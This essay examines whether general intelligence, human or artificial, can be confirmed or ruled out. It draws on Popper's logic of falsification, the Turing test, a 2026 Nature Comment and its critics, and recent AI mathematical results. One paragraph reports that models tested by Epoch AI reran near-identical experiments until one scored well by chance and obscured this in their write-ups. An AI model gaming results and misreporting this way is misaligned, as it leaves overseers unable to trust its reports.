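# Can science confirm or exclude general intelligence, and should it wait for evidence before studying it?

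## What is being asked, and what would count as an answer

General intelligence is an ability, or a set of abilities, for learning or doing well at a wide range of cognitive tasks. Psychologists have argued for more than a century about whether people have it, and AI researchers now argue about whether a machine has it or could. In December 2025 Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, called the concept "complete BS" (Fast Company, *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided*, 2025). Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that brains are "extremely general" (The Decoder, *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS*).

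LeCun and Hassabis agree on more than their tone suggests. LeCun grants that people are general across the problems they can imagine, and Hassabis grants that any finite system has to specialise to some extent. They disagree about what should count as "general", and until someone defines the term, it is hard to name an experiment that would change either man's mind.

### Three things with one name

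Psychologists studying general intelligence mostly study g, the statistical factor that summarises the positive correlations among people's scores on different mental tests. Charles Spearman, the English psychologist who introduced g, found that pupils with good marks in one subject tended to have good marks in others. French and English marks correlated at 0.67 (0 would mean no linear relation, 1 a perfect one), according to *General intelligence*, an encyclopedia entry on the forum LessWrong. Because g describes differences between people, there would be nothing for it to summarise in a population where everyone scored the same. Whether g also names a cause inside the head is a separate question. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) describes a "deflationary" reading on which g is only shorthand for the correlations.

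AI researchers who speak of human general intelligence usually mean the broad learning ability that separates humans from chimpanzees. The LessWrong entry illustrates it by comparing humans with animals that build. Bees make hives and beavers make dams by instinct, but a person can study both and design a huge dam with a honeycomb inside it. People also produced special relativity and skyscrapers without having an instinct for either. Nearly all humans have this ability, so the term in this sense refers to what people share rather than how they vary.

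Most writers use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean a machine that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. The term caught on in the late 1990s and early 2000s among computer scientists who thought their field had narrowed to single tasks such as chess, as Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute recounts in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*. This definition ties breadth to human-level performance, but a machine could have the first without the second. *General intelligence* raises the possibility of a machine that learns across far more domains than a chimpanzee does but still performs below the human level, perhaps because it lacks the special equipment that evolution gave people for running, throwing stones and outwitting each other.

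Evidence for one of these need not be evidence for another, as an example from the same entry shows. Suppose somebody tests a few hundred pigeons on speed and turning radius and finds that the birds that do well on one measure also do well on the other. That would be a flying counterpart of g ("Fly-Q" in the entry). It would help a bettor pick the winner of a pigeon race, but it would be almost useless to an engineer trying to build the first aeroplane, who needs to know how birds stay up at all. If all the pigeons were exact copies of one another, with identical scores, the factor would vanish but the birds would still fly. So showing that g is a poor guide to the mind does not show that people cannot learn widely, and a robust g does not explain how they do. According to the entry, g is still weak evidence of general ability, since it would probably not exist if people had none, but the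 gap between humans and chimpanzees is much stronger evidence.

Evidence of general ability in people is also weaker evidence of it in machines. Someone who passes the bar exam can probably do a good deal of other legal work, because those abilities tend to occur together in people. Mitchell points out in Scientific American that a machine with the same score may lack the other abilities, since exams of this kind do not distinguish a system that reproduces its training data from one with flexible ability. Her objection to inferring those abilities from the score holds however good the machines become.

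### Generality and universality

To speak of a "wide range" of tasks, we have to say which tasks we are counting. Let K stand for a stated collection of tasks, such as all school examinations or everything a person can do at a computer. Generality is breadth of competence, or of learning ability, across K, and it comes in degrees. A chimpanzee has some, but less than a person. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, has almost none, because it plans only among legal moves on the board. *General intelligence* points out that AlphaGo could not have thought of ruining its opponent's sleep with a prank phone call.

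Universality is competence at every possible task, and no finite system has it. Suppose the task is to identify a long random string from its hash, a kind of fingerprint that is easy to compute and, if the method is secure, infeasible to reverse. A trivial program with the string stored inside it can answer at once. No mind that fits inside the physical universe could work out the answer without looking inside the program or tricking it into revealing the string. Any system, however capable, will therefore do worse than some trivial program at some task.

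Hassabis complained that LeCun had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with superhuman adaptable intelligence* summarises the argument LeCun and his co-authors have since made against definitions of AGI. They argue that definitions that aim at true generality conflict with the no-free-lunch theorem, a mathematical result showing that no single algorithm is best at all problems, while definitions that stop at the human range are not general. The second objection holds only if "general" means "universal". If generality comes in degrees, one system can have more of it than another across a stated range, just as one road can be wider than another without being infinitely wide.

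People choose K, though, and they choose it differently. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by "most economically valuable work". The computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed counting the fraction of human jobs that machines can do acceptably. A test often credited to Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, requires a machine to walk into a stranger's house and make coffee, which excludes anything without a body. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that each of these choices rests on a judgement about which work is worth doing, and that researchers often present the choice as a technical one. Google DeepMind researchers proposed a ladder of AGI levels in 2023 and placed ChatGPT on the "emerging" rung, but Scientific American noted that they did not specify which tasks to use or how many of them separate a narrow system from a general one. Under a standard like that, two people can both be right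 about what a machine does and still disagree about whether it is general.

### What a single observation can do

Even with K settled, the answer depends largely on the logical form of the claim. Karl Popper gave the classic treatment in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (published in German in 1934 and in English in 1959). Observation can verify a claim by proving it true or falsify it by proving it false, but some claims allow only one of these.

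One black swan verifies the existential statement "There is a black swan." No number of white swans falsifies it, because a black one may be on a lake nobody has visited. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* makes the same point with unicorns, whose existence no failed search disproves. The reverse holds for the universal statement "All swans are white", which one black swan falsifies and no number of white ones verifies, because denying a universal statement means asserting an existential one. Popper accordingly read the laws of nature as prohibitions. He restated the conservation of energy as the claim that there is no perpetual motion machine, which anyone who built one would refute.

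Popper held that a claim must be falsifiable to be scientific, though not to be meaningful, which left bare existential statements outside science. He recognized the objection that physicists do assert the existence of things they have not yet found, and answered it with the case of hafnium, element 72. The periodic system implied that it existed, but on his account attempts to find it failed until Niels Bohr deduced several of its properties from his theory, so that searchers had something definite to look for. An existential claim on its own rules nothing out, but as part of a theory that describes what the thing is like, it can make the whole theory easier to test. On their own, the claims that people have a general ability and that machines could have one lack such a description, as the claim that element 72 existed did before Bohr's work.

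### Claims that mix the two forms

The claim at the centre of the AI dispute is neither purely existential nor purely universal. "Some system can do every task in K" has both parts:

there is a system x such that, for every task t in K, x can do t.

If K is unlimited, no finite set of observations can verify or falsify the claim. To verify it, somebody would have to produce a system and show that it can do every task, but however many tasks it completes, others remain untested. To falsify the claim, somebody would have to show that every system fails at some task. One system's failure rules out only that system, because another may do better, including one that nobody has built yet.

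Denying the claim is just as hard to test. The denial says that for every system there is some task in K that it cannot do, and Popper had encountered statements of this form in probability theory. One example is "after every head, a tail will come up sooner or later". A long run of heads does not refute it, because a tail may still come up, and no record of past tosses can establish that it holds for every future head. Popper attributed the problem to the statement setting no limit on how long the tail can take. "Every head is immediately followed by a tail" is easy to refute by tossing a penny. Similarly, "every system fails at some task" becomes testable when its defender names the tasks.

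The table shows how the position changes as the claim becomes more definite, assuming an observer can tell whether a given system can do a given task.

| Claim | Can a finite set of observations verify it? | Can a finite set of observations falsify it? |
|---|---|---|
| There is a black swan | Yes | No |
| All swans are white | No | Yes |
| Some system can do every task in K (K unlimited) | No | No |
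| This system can do every task in K (K unlimited) | No | Yes |
| Some system can do every task in K (K finite) | Yes | No |
| This system can do every task in K (K finite) | Yes | Yes |

A finite K makes the largest difference. If K is a list of 500 tasks, "every task in K" stands for 500 separate statements, which an examiner can check one by one. But passing all 500 does not logically imply competence at a 501st. Limiting the systems also helps. The claim "some model on sale today can do all 500" can be refuted, because an examiner could try every model on sale.

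The word "can" complicates the table's assumption. A person who can do long division sometimes gets a sum wrong, so one failure does not strictly contradict the claim that a system can do a task. An examiner therefore needs a conventional rule, such as nine successes in ten attempts. Popper conceded more broadly that a determined defender of a theory can always escape a refutation by blaming the experiment, adding an assumption or quietly changing a definition. He thought that scientific method should forbid such moves because logic does not.

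Definitions of AGI have changed. According to Mitchell, the common ones lost their connection with the physical world once it became clear that machines would keep struggling to handle objects, which made the definitions easier to meet. Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini programme, describes a change in the other direction. In The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity*, he says he would probably have called today's models AGI if he had seen them seven years ago, but he now thinks they lack the ability to learn from experience and to produce real breakthroughs. There may be good reasons for either change, but results can't test the claim if somebody picks K after seeing them.

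### Confirmation by degrees

Few people in this debate claim that a system can do *every* task in some range. The usual definition of AGI includes the words "almost all", which makes the claim statistical. If a machine can do at least 95 percent of the tasks in K, a single failure is no surprise. Even a long run of failures does not strictly contradict the claim if examiners have tried only a sample of the tasks. Popper discussed the similar case of a coin that is assumed to be fair but lands the same way every time. No finite run of tosses is logically incompatible with fairness, but physicists reject such a hypothesis anyway. Popper explained this as a decision to treat extremely improbable events as ruled out.

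Most science relies on confirmation, which is weaker than proof. In the ordinary sense, evidence confirms a claim by making it more probable, and it can do so to different degrees. Suppose that a machine passes 20 tasks out of 20, and that the tasks are a fair sample of K. If its true success rate is 95 percent, a perfect score has a probability of about 0.36. If the true rate is 50 percent, the probability is about one in a million. The result is about 376,000 times as probable on the first hypothesis as on the second, so a sceptic who had put the odds at 1,000 to 1 against the higher rate should now put them at about 376 to 1 in favour. This is still not proof, because a mediocre machine could have been lucky. The calculation also depends heavily on the sample being fair.

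Popper rejected this approach. He thought the difficulties in assigning probabilities to theories were insurmountable, and he pointed out that the easiest way to make a claim probable is to make it say very little. "This machine can do some tasks" is almost certainly true, but it tells us almost nothing. He preferred to judge a theory by the severity of the tests it had survived, which he called its degree of corroboration. For general intelligence, the choice between the two accounts matters less than it might, because both give varied evidence more weight than repeated evidence. On Popper's account, once a theory is well corroborated, another success of the same kind adds very little, while a success in a new field can add a great deal. For example, a machine's thousandth solved arithmetic problem is weaker evidence of breadth than the first contract it drafts or the first theorem it proves.

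The computer scientist Pei Wang reaches a similar position in *A General Theory of Intelligence*. He argues that scientific knowledge is general, so one case can neither verify nor falsify it, but each new case should slightly change how well supported it is. He also requires claims to be specific, and many statements about AGI are not. A forecast that a share price will fall "whenever it is too high" is always correct but nearly useless, because it doesn't define "too high". "A sufficiently advanced machine will be generally intelligent" has the same fault, and evidence can't confirm it to any useful degree until somebody specifies how advanced the machine must be and what counts as generally intelligent.

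### Four questions to keep apart

People who ask whether science can settle the matter of general intelligence are usually asking several things at once.

1. Does the term refer to anything? Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at Berkeley, told Scientific American that "There's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural." If she is right, there is nothing to detect, and better tests will not help.
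2. Can anyone show that it is present? The answer may differ for g, for the human ability to learn and for AGI, and for each of them it depends on K and on whether the demand is for verification or only for confirmation.
3. Can anyone show that it is absent, or impossible? Observation can count against a particular machine. To exclude all possible machines takes a proof, and a proof against universality leaves generality where it was.
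4. Must detection come before study? On the detection-first view, science should leave general intelligence aside until there is plausible evidence that it exists. This is advice about the order of research, so two people could agree on every fact about minds and machines and still disagree about it. With hafnium, the theory came first.

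## The view that general intelligence can be observed and has been

People judge one another's intelligence all the time without a theory of intelligence. A teacher who hears a pupil explain a poem, find the mistake in a sum and talk two friends out of a quarrel concludes that the pupil is bright in a fairly general way. Some philosophers and computer scientists think that we should judge machines in a similar way, and that the best of them have already shown general intelligence.

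### Turing's test

Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, opened *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) with the question "Can machines think?" He considered the question too vague to discuss and replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both out of sight, and has to say which is which. Typing hides voice and appearance, which Turing considered irrelevant, but the interrogator can still ask about sonnets, sums or chess. A machine that can do only one thing loses when the subject changes, so the game tests breadth as well as skill.

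Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have at most a 70 percent chance of correctly telling the machine from the human after five minutes. Machines took longer than that to do so well, but then did much better. In March 2025, researchers at the University of California San Diego found that judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73 percent of the time, much more often than they picked the actual people, as Erika Johnson writes in the university's account.

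The margin is a little suspicious, because judges who find a machine more human than humans must be relying partly on mistaken ideas about how people write. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus make a similar complaint in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* about Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that posed as a teenage boy and that some reports credited with passing the test. They say such programs exploit superficial cues and the gullibility of non-expert judges. Passing the test is some evidence of conversational ability, but the test is easy because it is only a short chat with a stranger.

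### From behaviour to ability

Turing expected the objection that a machine might produce the right words without thinking. He replied that anyone who applies it strictly cannot be sure that other people think either, since nobody has direct access to another mind. In practice, we follow what he called "the polite convention that everyone thinks".

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a Comment that Nature published in February 2026, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues argue that we should judge whether machines understand in the same way we judge whether people do. Nobody looks inside other people's heads to verify that they understand, they write; "we infer it from behaviour, conversation and problem-solving". The philosophy news site Daily Nous quotes the passage in its post *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*

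This is an inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that explains the evidence better than its rivals. Suppose a new colleague drafts a contract, repairs a spreadsheet and calms an angry customer in one week. She might have memorised how to do each task, been lucky or had help. But each of these explanations requires another coincidence for every new kind of success, whereas a broad ability would explain all of them.

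As with the machine that passed 20 tasks out of 20, the strength of the evidence depends on how probable the same behaviour would be without the ability. For people, that probability is usually tiny, so a modest amount of evidence can support a strong conclusion. Much of the argument about machines is over how large the probability is for them. A program built from a vast amount of human writing can produce good answers in ways that a new colleague cannot.

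### The argument of Chen and colleagues

Chen wrote the Comment with Mikhail Belkin, a machine learning theorist; Leon Bergen, a linguist and computer scientist; and David Danks, who works on data science and philosophy. They had discussed the question for a year at San Diego. The Comment is about large language models (LLMs), programs that engineers train on enormous amounts of text, at first by having them predict what comes next.

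They start from the familiar standard that a general intelligence can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. This requires both breadth (mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning, creative work) and depth, meaning strong performance in those fields. They use clear cases instead of a threshold, because they think any exact threshold would be arbitrary. Humans are the standard example of general intelligence, while a pocket calculator lacks it even though it calculates better than any human.

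Next they remove requirements that people fail to meet. As Johnson reports, general intelligence does not require perfection, since experts make mistakes in their own fields, or mastery of every task, since no individual has it. It also does not require a human design or abilities beyond the human range. Chen says that the public debate often confuses general intelligence with superintelligence.

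In the third step, Chen and colleagues arrange the evidence in three tiers of increasing difficulty, because no single test is decisive. The Turing-test tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier requires gold-medal results at academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. They judged that leading models had met the first two tiers. They do not think it fair to demand the third of a machine, since very few people meet it.

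They conclude, in Chen's words, that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too." Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* had argued for this view earlier, saying that language models are already general-purpose, though later AI will make them look slow and unreliable, just as ENIAC, the 1945 computer, was general-purpose but looks slow and unreliable today. The Comment added an explicit standard of evidence, which critics can dispute.

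### What the definition leaves out

Several critics attacked the way the Comment uses its definition of general intelligence. Critics also argue that intelligence needs a body. The Comment replies that the physicist Stephen Hawking dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech without being any less intelligent, and that people would credit a disembodied alien on the radio with intelligence too. Daniel Story, commenting on Daily Nous, noticed that this reply fits poorly with the Comment's definition, which is based on what humans can do, because it dismisses physical tasks as an "anthropocentric bias". Story seems right. The alien might be highly intelligent and still fail the definition if controlling a body counts as a cognitive task. The Comment could restrict its list to tasks that need no body, but its result would then hold only for that list.

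Agency causes a similar difficulty. The Comment concedes that present models do not form their own goals, and compares them to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked. Will Conner, another commenter, objected that general intelligence may require forming new goals in new situations. A contributor to *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, a discussion on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, developed the objection, arguing that nobody has specified the task in an open-ended situation, so a general intelligence has to work out what is worth doing, and that if the user always does this, the generality belongs to the user. Another contributor replied that models already set themselves subgoals while working through a problem, and that they lack independent goals mostly because companies want predictable products. That reply treats agency as another ability to test for,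 which is how the empirical view should treat it.

The Comment's answer on learning is weaker. Children learn a concept from a few examples, while language models need huge amounts of data. The Comment says that a chess master who needed ten years to reach a given level plays as well as one who needed one year. That is true of chess, but general intelligence includes the ability to learn new tasks, and the person who needed ten years showed much less of that ability. An office worker who needed a million examples to learn each new procedure could not do the job.

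### The table of right answers

The philosopher Ned Block published the best-known objection to behavioural tests in 1981. He described a machine that contains a table of every conversation an interrogator could hold in an hour, with a sensible reply written by its programmers for every turn. The machine looks up what the interrogator has typed so far and prints the next line. It would pass Turing's test, yet it only searches a list. Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, raised this objection against Chen and colleagues on both blogs. He argued that their definition "fails immediately" because such a table could handle any task done through a keyboard, and that the only intelligence involved is that of the programmers.

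One traditional reply is that nobody could build the table. Suppose the interrogator types 500 words and could sensibly have chosen between just two words at each point. The table then needs about 2^500, or 3 × 10^150, entries, and the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. Maudlin objects that once we know some unintelligent system could produce the behaviour, the size of the smallest such system is an open question. He thinks LLMs show that it can be much smaller than the universe, because they produce mostly good outputs without intelligence.

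Maudlin is right about definitions, because intelligent behaviour does not logically guarantee intelligence if the table is possible even in principle. But Chen and colleagues also infer intelligence as the best explanation of the behaviour, and the best explanation only has to be better than its credible rivals. The calculation rules out the table as an explanation of any machine that exists. However an LLM works, it must produce replies to conversations that nobody wrote down in advance. Maudlin also assumes that LLMs are unintelligent when he uses them as the smaller example, and that is the point in dispute.

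Maudlin's second argument is about the inference itself. A quick look is enough to recognise fruit in a grocer's shop, unless the shopper knows that many people have been making things that look like fruit. In the same way, he says, it matters whether a good answer came from an unaided human brain or from a computer that engineers built, and taking this into account is sound reasoning, not bias.

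Mitchell's example of the bar exam, with invented numbers, shows how much background information can matter. Suppose an unaided person with broad legal ability has a one in two chance of passing, and a person without it has a one in a thousand chance. A pass then multiplies the odds of ability by 500. If a machine has the answers in its training data, it may have a one in two chance with or without that ability, in which case its pass is no evidence of ability. An examiner can fix this by setting problems whose answers did not exist when engineers trained the machine. Asked on Daily Nous whether outputs alone could ever be good enough, Maudlin said no. His argument about background information doesn't support that answer, because enough success on new problems can outweigh a low starting probability. The answer follows only if "intelligence" *means* doing things in roughly the way people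 do them, and Chen and colleagues reject that meaning.

### Behaviour and mechanism

Nature printed letters criticizing the Comment. One was a short version of the article by Quattrociocchi and colleagues, who argue that the Comment mistakes "increasingly sophisticated statistical approximations" for intelligence. They also object to the evidence from benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions in AI, because benchmarks isolate narrow skills and companies train models on them or on similar material. This is another reason to doubt machines' exam scores, as Mitchell does.

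They also argue that similar behaviour can come from different processes. Pigeons can learn to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, even when the pictures are new to them, but nobody concludes that pigeons reason flexibly. They also describe an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often agreed. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, though, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models gave confident ratings even when there were signs of the uncertainty in the material.

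This is good evidence of a difference, but the experimenters found it by looking at behaviour, and it showed up only when they scored confidence as well as the final rating. The experiment therefore supports improving tests more than abandoning them. Quattrociocchi and colleagues' argument is also in tension with the source they cite for the original meaning of AGI. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence in 2007 as an agent's ability to achieve goals across a broad range of environments. That definition sets a high standard of performance but doesn't require any particular mechanism.

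Alfredo Vannacci (2026) took the question of mechanism further in another letter to Nature, *AI and the human mind*. The Comment treats people and LLMs as two black boxes to be compared by their outputs, a symmetry he calls fictitious. He argues that people are the natural case from which we get the concept of intelligence, and that we have no alternative explanation for their behaviour. Engineers built LLMs and know the principle on which they work, the statistical optimisation of token prediction (a token is a word or part of one). Vannacci thinks this principle is enough to explain the outputs without invoking understanding. He does not call AGI impossible, but says that establishing it would require evidence that a system's known mechanism cannot fully account for its behaviour.

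"Token prediction" describes what engineers trained the system to do but doesn't explain how the system does this. Bergen told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful", and that nobody has a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged. A contributor to Leiter Reports pointed to research on the internal workings of trained models. In 2022 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, described small circuits called induction heads, which are part of the mechanism behind next-token prediction. They find an earlier occurrence of a pattern in the current text and use it to continue the present one, even for patterns that were not in the model's training data.

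Vannacci also proposes a standard of evidence that no physical system could meet. If neuroscientists one day explain human reasoning completely in terms of nerve cells, people will still be intelligent. A complete account of a mechanism may explain how a system is intelligent, so it need not count against the claim that the system is intelligent. A weaker form of his asymmetry does hold, because we know much more about where an LLM's answers might have come from than about where a person's might have. That knowledge should affect how much each answer counts.

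Eryk Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, finds the whole procedure circular. Turing proposed human-like language as a sign of thought, engineers then built machines to produce it, and people now treat that sign as proof. This resembles Maudlin's example of artificial fruit, but here the manufacturer knows what the shopper will check. Salvaggio makes an exception for computer code. Because code either runs or fails, a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to tell from one that can. This exception is large, since it should cover any task whose result an examiner can check without being swayed by the prose.

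The philosopher Edward Feser rejects the inference in Catholic World Report's *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*. He defines intelligence as forming concepts, combining them into propositions and reasoning from one proposition to another. He compares AI with the stage magicians Penn and Teller. Nobody asks whether real magic is the "best explanation" of their tricks, because we know that their methods can only imitate magic. Feser argues that computers, similarly, can only imitate intelligence, however well, because they respond to the physical form of symbols and never to their meaning. If Feser is right, no test result is relevant. But we already know that sleight of hand is not magic, whereas whether computation can amount to reasoning is the point in dispute. A reader of the article accused Feser of assuming his conclusion, as Feser accuses Chen and colleagues of doing.

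A difference in mechanism matters most to the empirical case when it predicts a failure. The legal philosopher Brian Leiter gives a testable example on his blog. Judges sometimes decide cases for reasons of policy or politics that they leave out of their written opinions. Language models learn from the opinions, so they decide cases the way law students do. Another contributor said that this shows ignorance, not a lack of intelligence, since a clever person who had read only the opinions would make the same mistake.

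### Problems without an answer key

Chen and colleagues also argue that a sceptic who predicts that models will fail at the next task, and who moves the prediction one task further on after each success, has stopped doing science. This is close to Popper's rule against rescuing a theory by quietly adjusting it. The objection applies to anyone who moves their standard, but not to Feser, who never predicted a failure, or to a critic who has named a standard and kept to it. Several people faced the choice of whether to move their standard for mathematics during 2026.

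Soon after the Comment appeared, a contributor to Leiter Reports wrote that there was no evidence that LLMs could produce original proofs and no reason to expect any. By then, the models had solved a few of the open questions left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Quattrociocchi and colleagues discounted those results as rapid search and recombination of existing techniques, and added that some Erdős problems were open only because few people had tried them. The researchers behind one batch of solutions likewise cautioned that the right expert could easily have answered any of the questions.

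AI then made progress on harder problems. In August, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported AI's first advance on the distribution of prime numbers, but said that the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture on that subject, was no closer to being solved than a week earlier. On October 6, OpenAI announced 377 results, including a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the conjecture. The number theorist Maksym Radziwiłł called its implications "staggering" in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

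On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. He released it as about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks each step of a proof, and the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed it the next day, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). No readable version exists yet. Alberto Romero's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026) recounts that Alpöge's attempt to write one passed 250,000 pages and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

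These proofs answer some of the critics' objections. The model could not have memorised the solution to a question that had been open for more than 160 years. Lean checks the logic of a proof, so persuasive writing cannot get a false one accepted. Critics can still describe the model as recombining known ideas, but that is now a much weaker objection. The quasi-Riemann proof introduced no new concepts, and Alexander Dunn, another number theorist, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas" in Quanta Magazine. If recombining known ideas is enough for a result this important, then a machine that only recombines can do some of the best work in the subject.

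The proofs alone do not show that AI has reached the third tier, though it is hard to see what more anyone could ask for depth in mathematics. By Alpöge's account, he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument, so they produced the Riemann proof together. The proof also covers only one field. Chen and colleagues deny that a calculator has general intelligence despite its superhuman arithmetic, and by the same reasoning a superhuman proof is evidence of depth but not of breadth.

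Some of that evidence is less favorable. In October the research group Epoch AI published *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), in which David Owen and Lynette Bye describe a test of whether models could invent a new technique for training AI. The benchmark was a recent human invention, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The researchers tested two models that had never seen the SDPO paper, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Each had 3,000 hours of processor time, no internet access and a strong existing method to beat. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Sol's technique, apparently copied from older methods, achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, and 15 percent once the researchers allowed for its slower training.

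Both models also reran nearly identical experiments until one scored better by chance, and their write-ups obscured this or mentioned it only in passing. Newer models, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper, did better but still fell short of the original. GPT-6 Astra scored best, but Owen and Bye attribute most of its score to memorisation. Some of the success came from knowing the answer, which is a mild and measurable form of Maudlin's worry.

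The models' failure to invent SDPO is limited evidence against Chen and colleagues, since it comes from a single task built around one invention. Most people would also fail, and most researchers probably would too, so the failure does not show that models fall below the human standard for general intelligence. It does show that great skill at proofs does not automatically carry over to experimental research, where results are noisy and nothing like Lean checks each step. The authors add that progress has been exceptionally fast and that the models did far better than models from a year earlier would have done.

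Results on ordinary office work are also mixed. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models tasks from their own workplace, such as designing graphics and planning research, and marked the work by the standard they use for colleagues. The best two models scored 65 percent on average. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summarise the verdict on automating those jobs as "not yet". In the same issue, they report that the best models had gone in six months from struggling with a difficult strategy video game to winning over 90 percent of runs at its basic level. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) had described a board-game benchmark on which models seemed to struggle to learn from experience, an ability that the Comment's chess comparison leaves out. If generality comes in degrees, we would expect these results from a system that has a good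 deal of it, spread unevenly.

### The assumption about people

All of this assumes that people have general intelligence. In a passage that the philosopher Kenny Easwaran quotes on Daily Nous, Chen and colleagues explicitly assume it, "as we think Turing would have done", and set aside the view that general intelligence does not exist even in humans. They call that view coherent and interesting but too disconnected from most discussion of AI.

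Easwaran thinks this is the important step, and he doubts the appeal to Turing. Turing's 1950 paper uses the word "intelligence" only once outside its title. Turing had a precise idea of universality, but it applied to computation, where a universal machine can run any other machine's program. Easwaran sees no clear sign that Turing would have extended the idea to intelligence. The claim of disconnection is also odd, since LeCun and Hassabis had argued in public about that view less than two months before the Comment came out.

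The definition is also ambiguous. "Almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do" might mean the tasks that at least one human can do. No individual qualifies on that reading, because nobody is at once a number theorist, a court interpreter and a composer. Or it might mean the tasks that a typical person can do. Typical people then qualify automatically, so the statement that humans have general intelligence is true by definition and we learn nothing from it about how the mind works. *Turing cycles* (2026), a short reply to the Comment, makes a related objection. It describes human-level intelligence as a "grab bag of abilities", so that the answer to the Comment's title question is yes in one sense and no in another.

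The assumption is a bigger problem for the larger claim that somebody has observed general intelligence than for the claim of parity. Chen claims only that the models have general intelligence insofar as people do. A reader who thinks people have only a collection of separate skills can accept every test result in the Comment and conclude that machines now have a similar collection.

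## The view that the term refers to nothing real

Chen and colleagues set aside the view that nobody, human or machine, has general intelligence. Its defenders include a Harvard psychologist, the Turing Award winner Yann LeCun and several philosophers. They make separate claims, and a reader can accept one without the others. Some deny that intelligence is a single quantity, LeCun denies that human intelligence is general, and others think the term isn't useful in science.

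### Intelligence for what?

Steven Pinker, the Harvard psychologist, accepts g. He compares it to horsepower, which is a meaningful measure of a car but doesn't explain how cars move. What he rejects is the "general intelligence" that AI researchers talk about, which he called meaningless in an essay of June 2022. The essay appeared on the blog of the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*

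Pinker complained that most definitions of AGI are circular or mystical. "Smarter than humans in every way" is circular because it doesn't say what "smarter" means, and the mystical definitions credit the machine with something close to omniscience. He defined intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. On this definition, whether a basketball play is clever can depend on whether the team is trying to win or lose, and on whether it is playing under professional or college rules. Goals have to come from outside intelligence, and in people natural selection built them in. Pinker concluded that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, and that engineers will never produce an AGI, "just better and better gadgets".

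Pinker's definition is sensible, but his conclusion doesn't follow from it. A key works only relative to a lock, yet a master key opens many locks. Similarly, one system may attain many goals in many environments, and its ability is general to that extent. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, start from nearly the same definition and say that the broader the range of goals and environments, the more general the intelligence. Pinker's conclusion also requires that the mechanisms serving different goals have so little in common that nobody could build a system to attain many of them, which is an empirical claim that a definition can't establish.

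The evidence for this view was stronger in 2022 than it is now. Pinker wrote that nobody was using GPT-3, a leading language model of the time, to answer email or write a legal brief, except to show how well it could fake one. People now use language models for both, and the same models write code and help prove theorems. Pinker could reply that a language model is still one gadget, designed for the single goal of extrapolating text, that happens to have many uses. But that one gadget serves a great many of its users' goals, which is roughly what defenders of general intelligence had in mind.

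### One scale or many

In a 2017 essay, "The Myth of a Superhuman AI", Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired, argued that intelligence has no single dimension, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. A squirrel that remembers where it buried thousands of acorns outperforms any person at that task but does worse at most others.

Tim Crane, a philosopher at Central European University in Vienna, agrees. In *There Is No Scale of Intelligence*, an interview with Arnold (2026), he says that "intelligent" is an evaluative word, like "moral" or "rational". People apply it to many kinds of performance, including tact, and he thinks there is no hidden nature behind the judgement for scientists to find. He therefore denies that there is any scale with a philosopher at the top and a bacterium at the bottom.

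Evaluative words can still refer to something worth studying. A doctor who calls a patient fit is making an evaluation, and fitness for sprinting differs from fitness for a marathon, but physiologists know a lot about the hearts and muscles of fit people. Crane more or less allows for this when he says there is a real question about what the human cognitive capacities are. That question includes whether any of those capacities is broad, which we can't answer by analysing the word.

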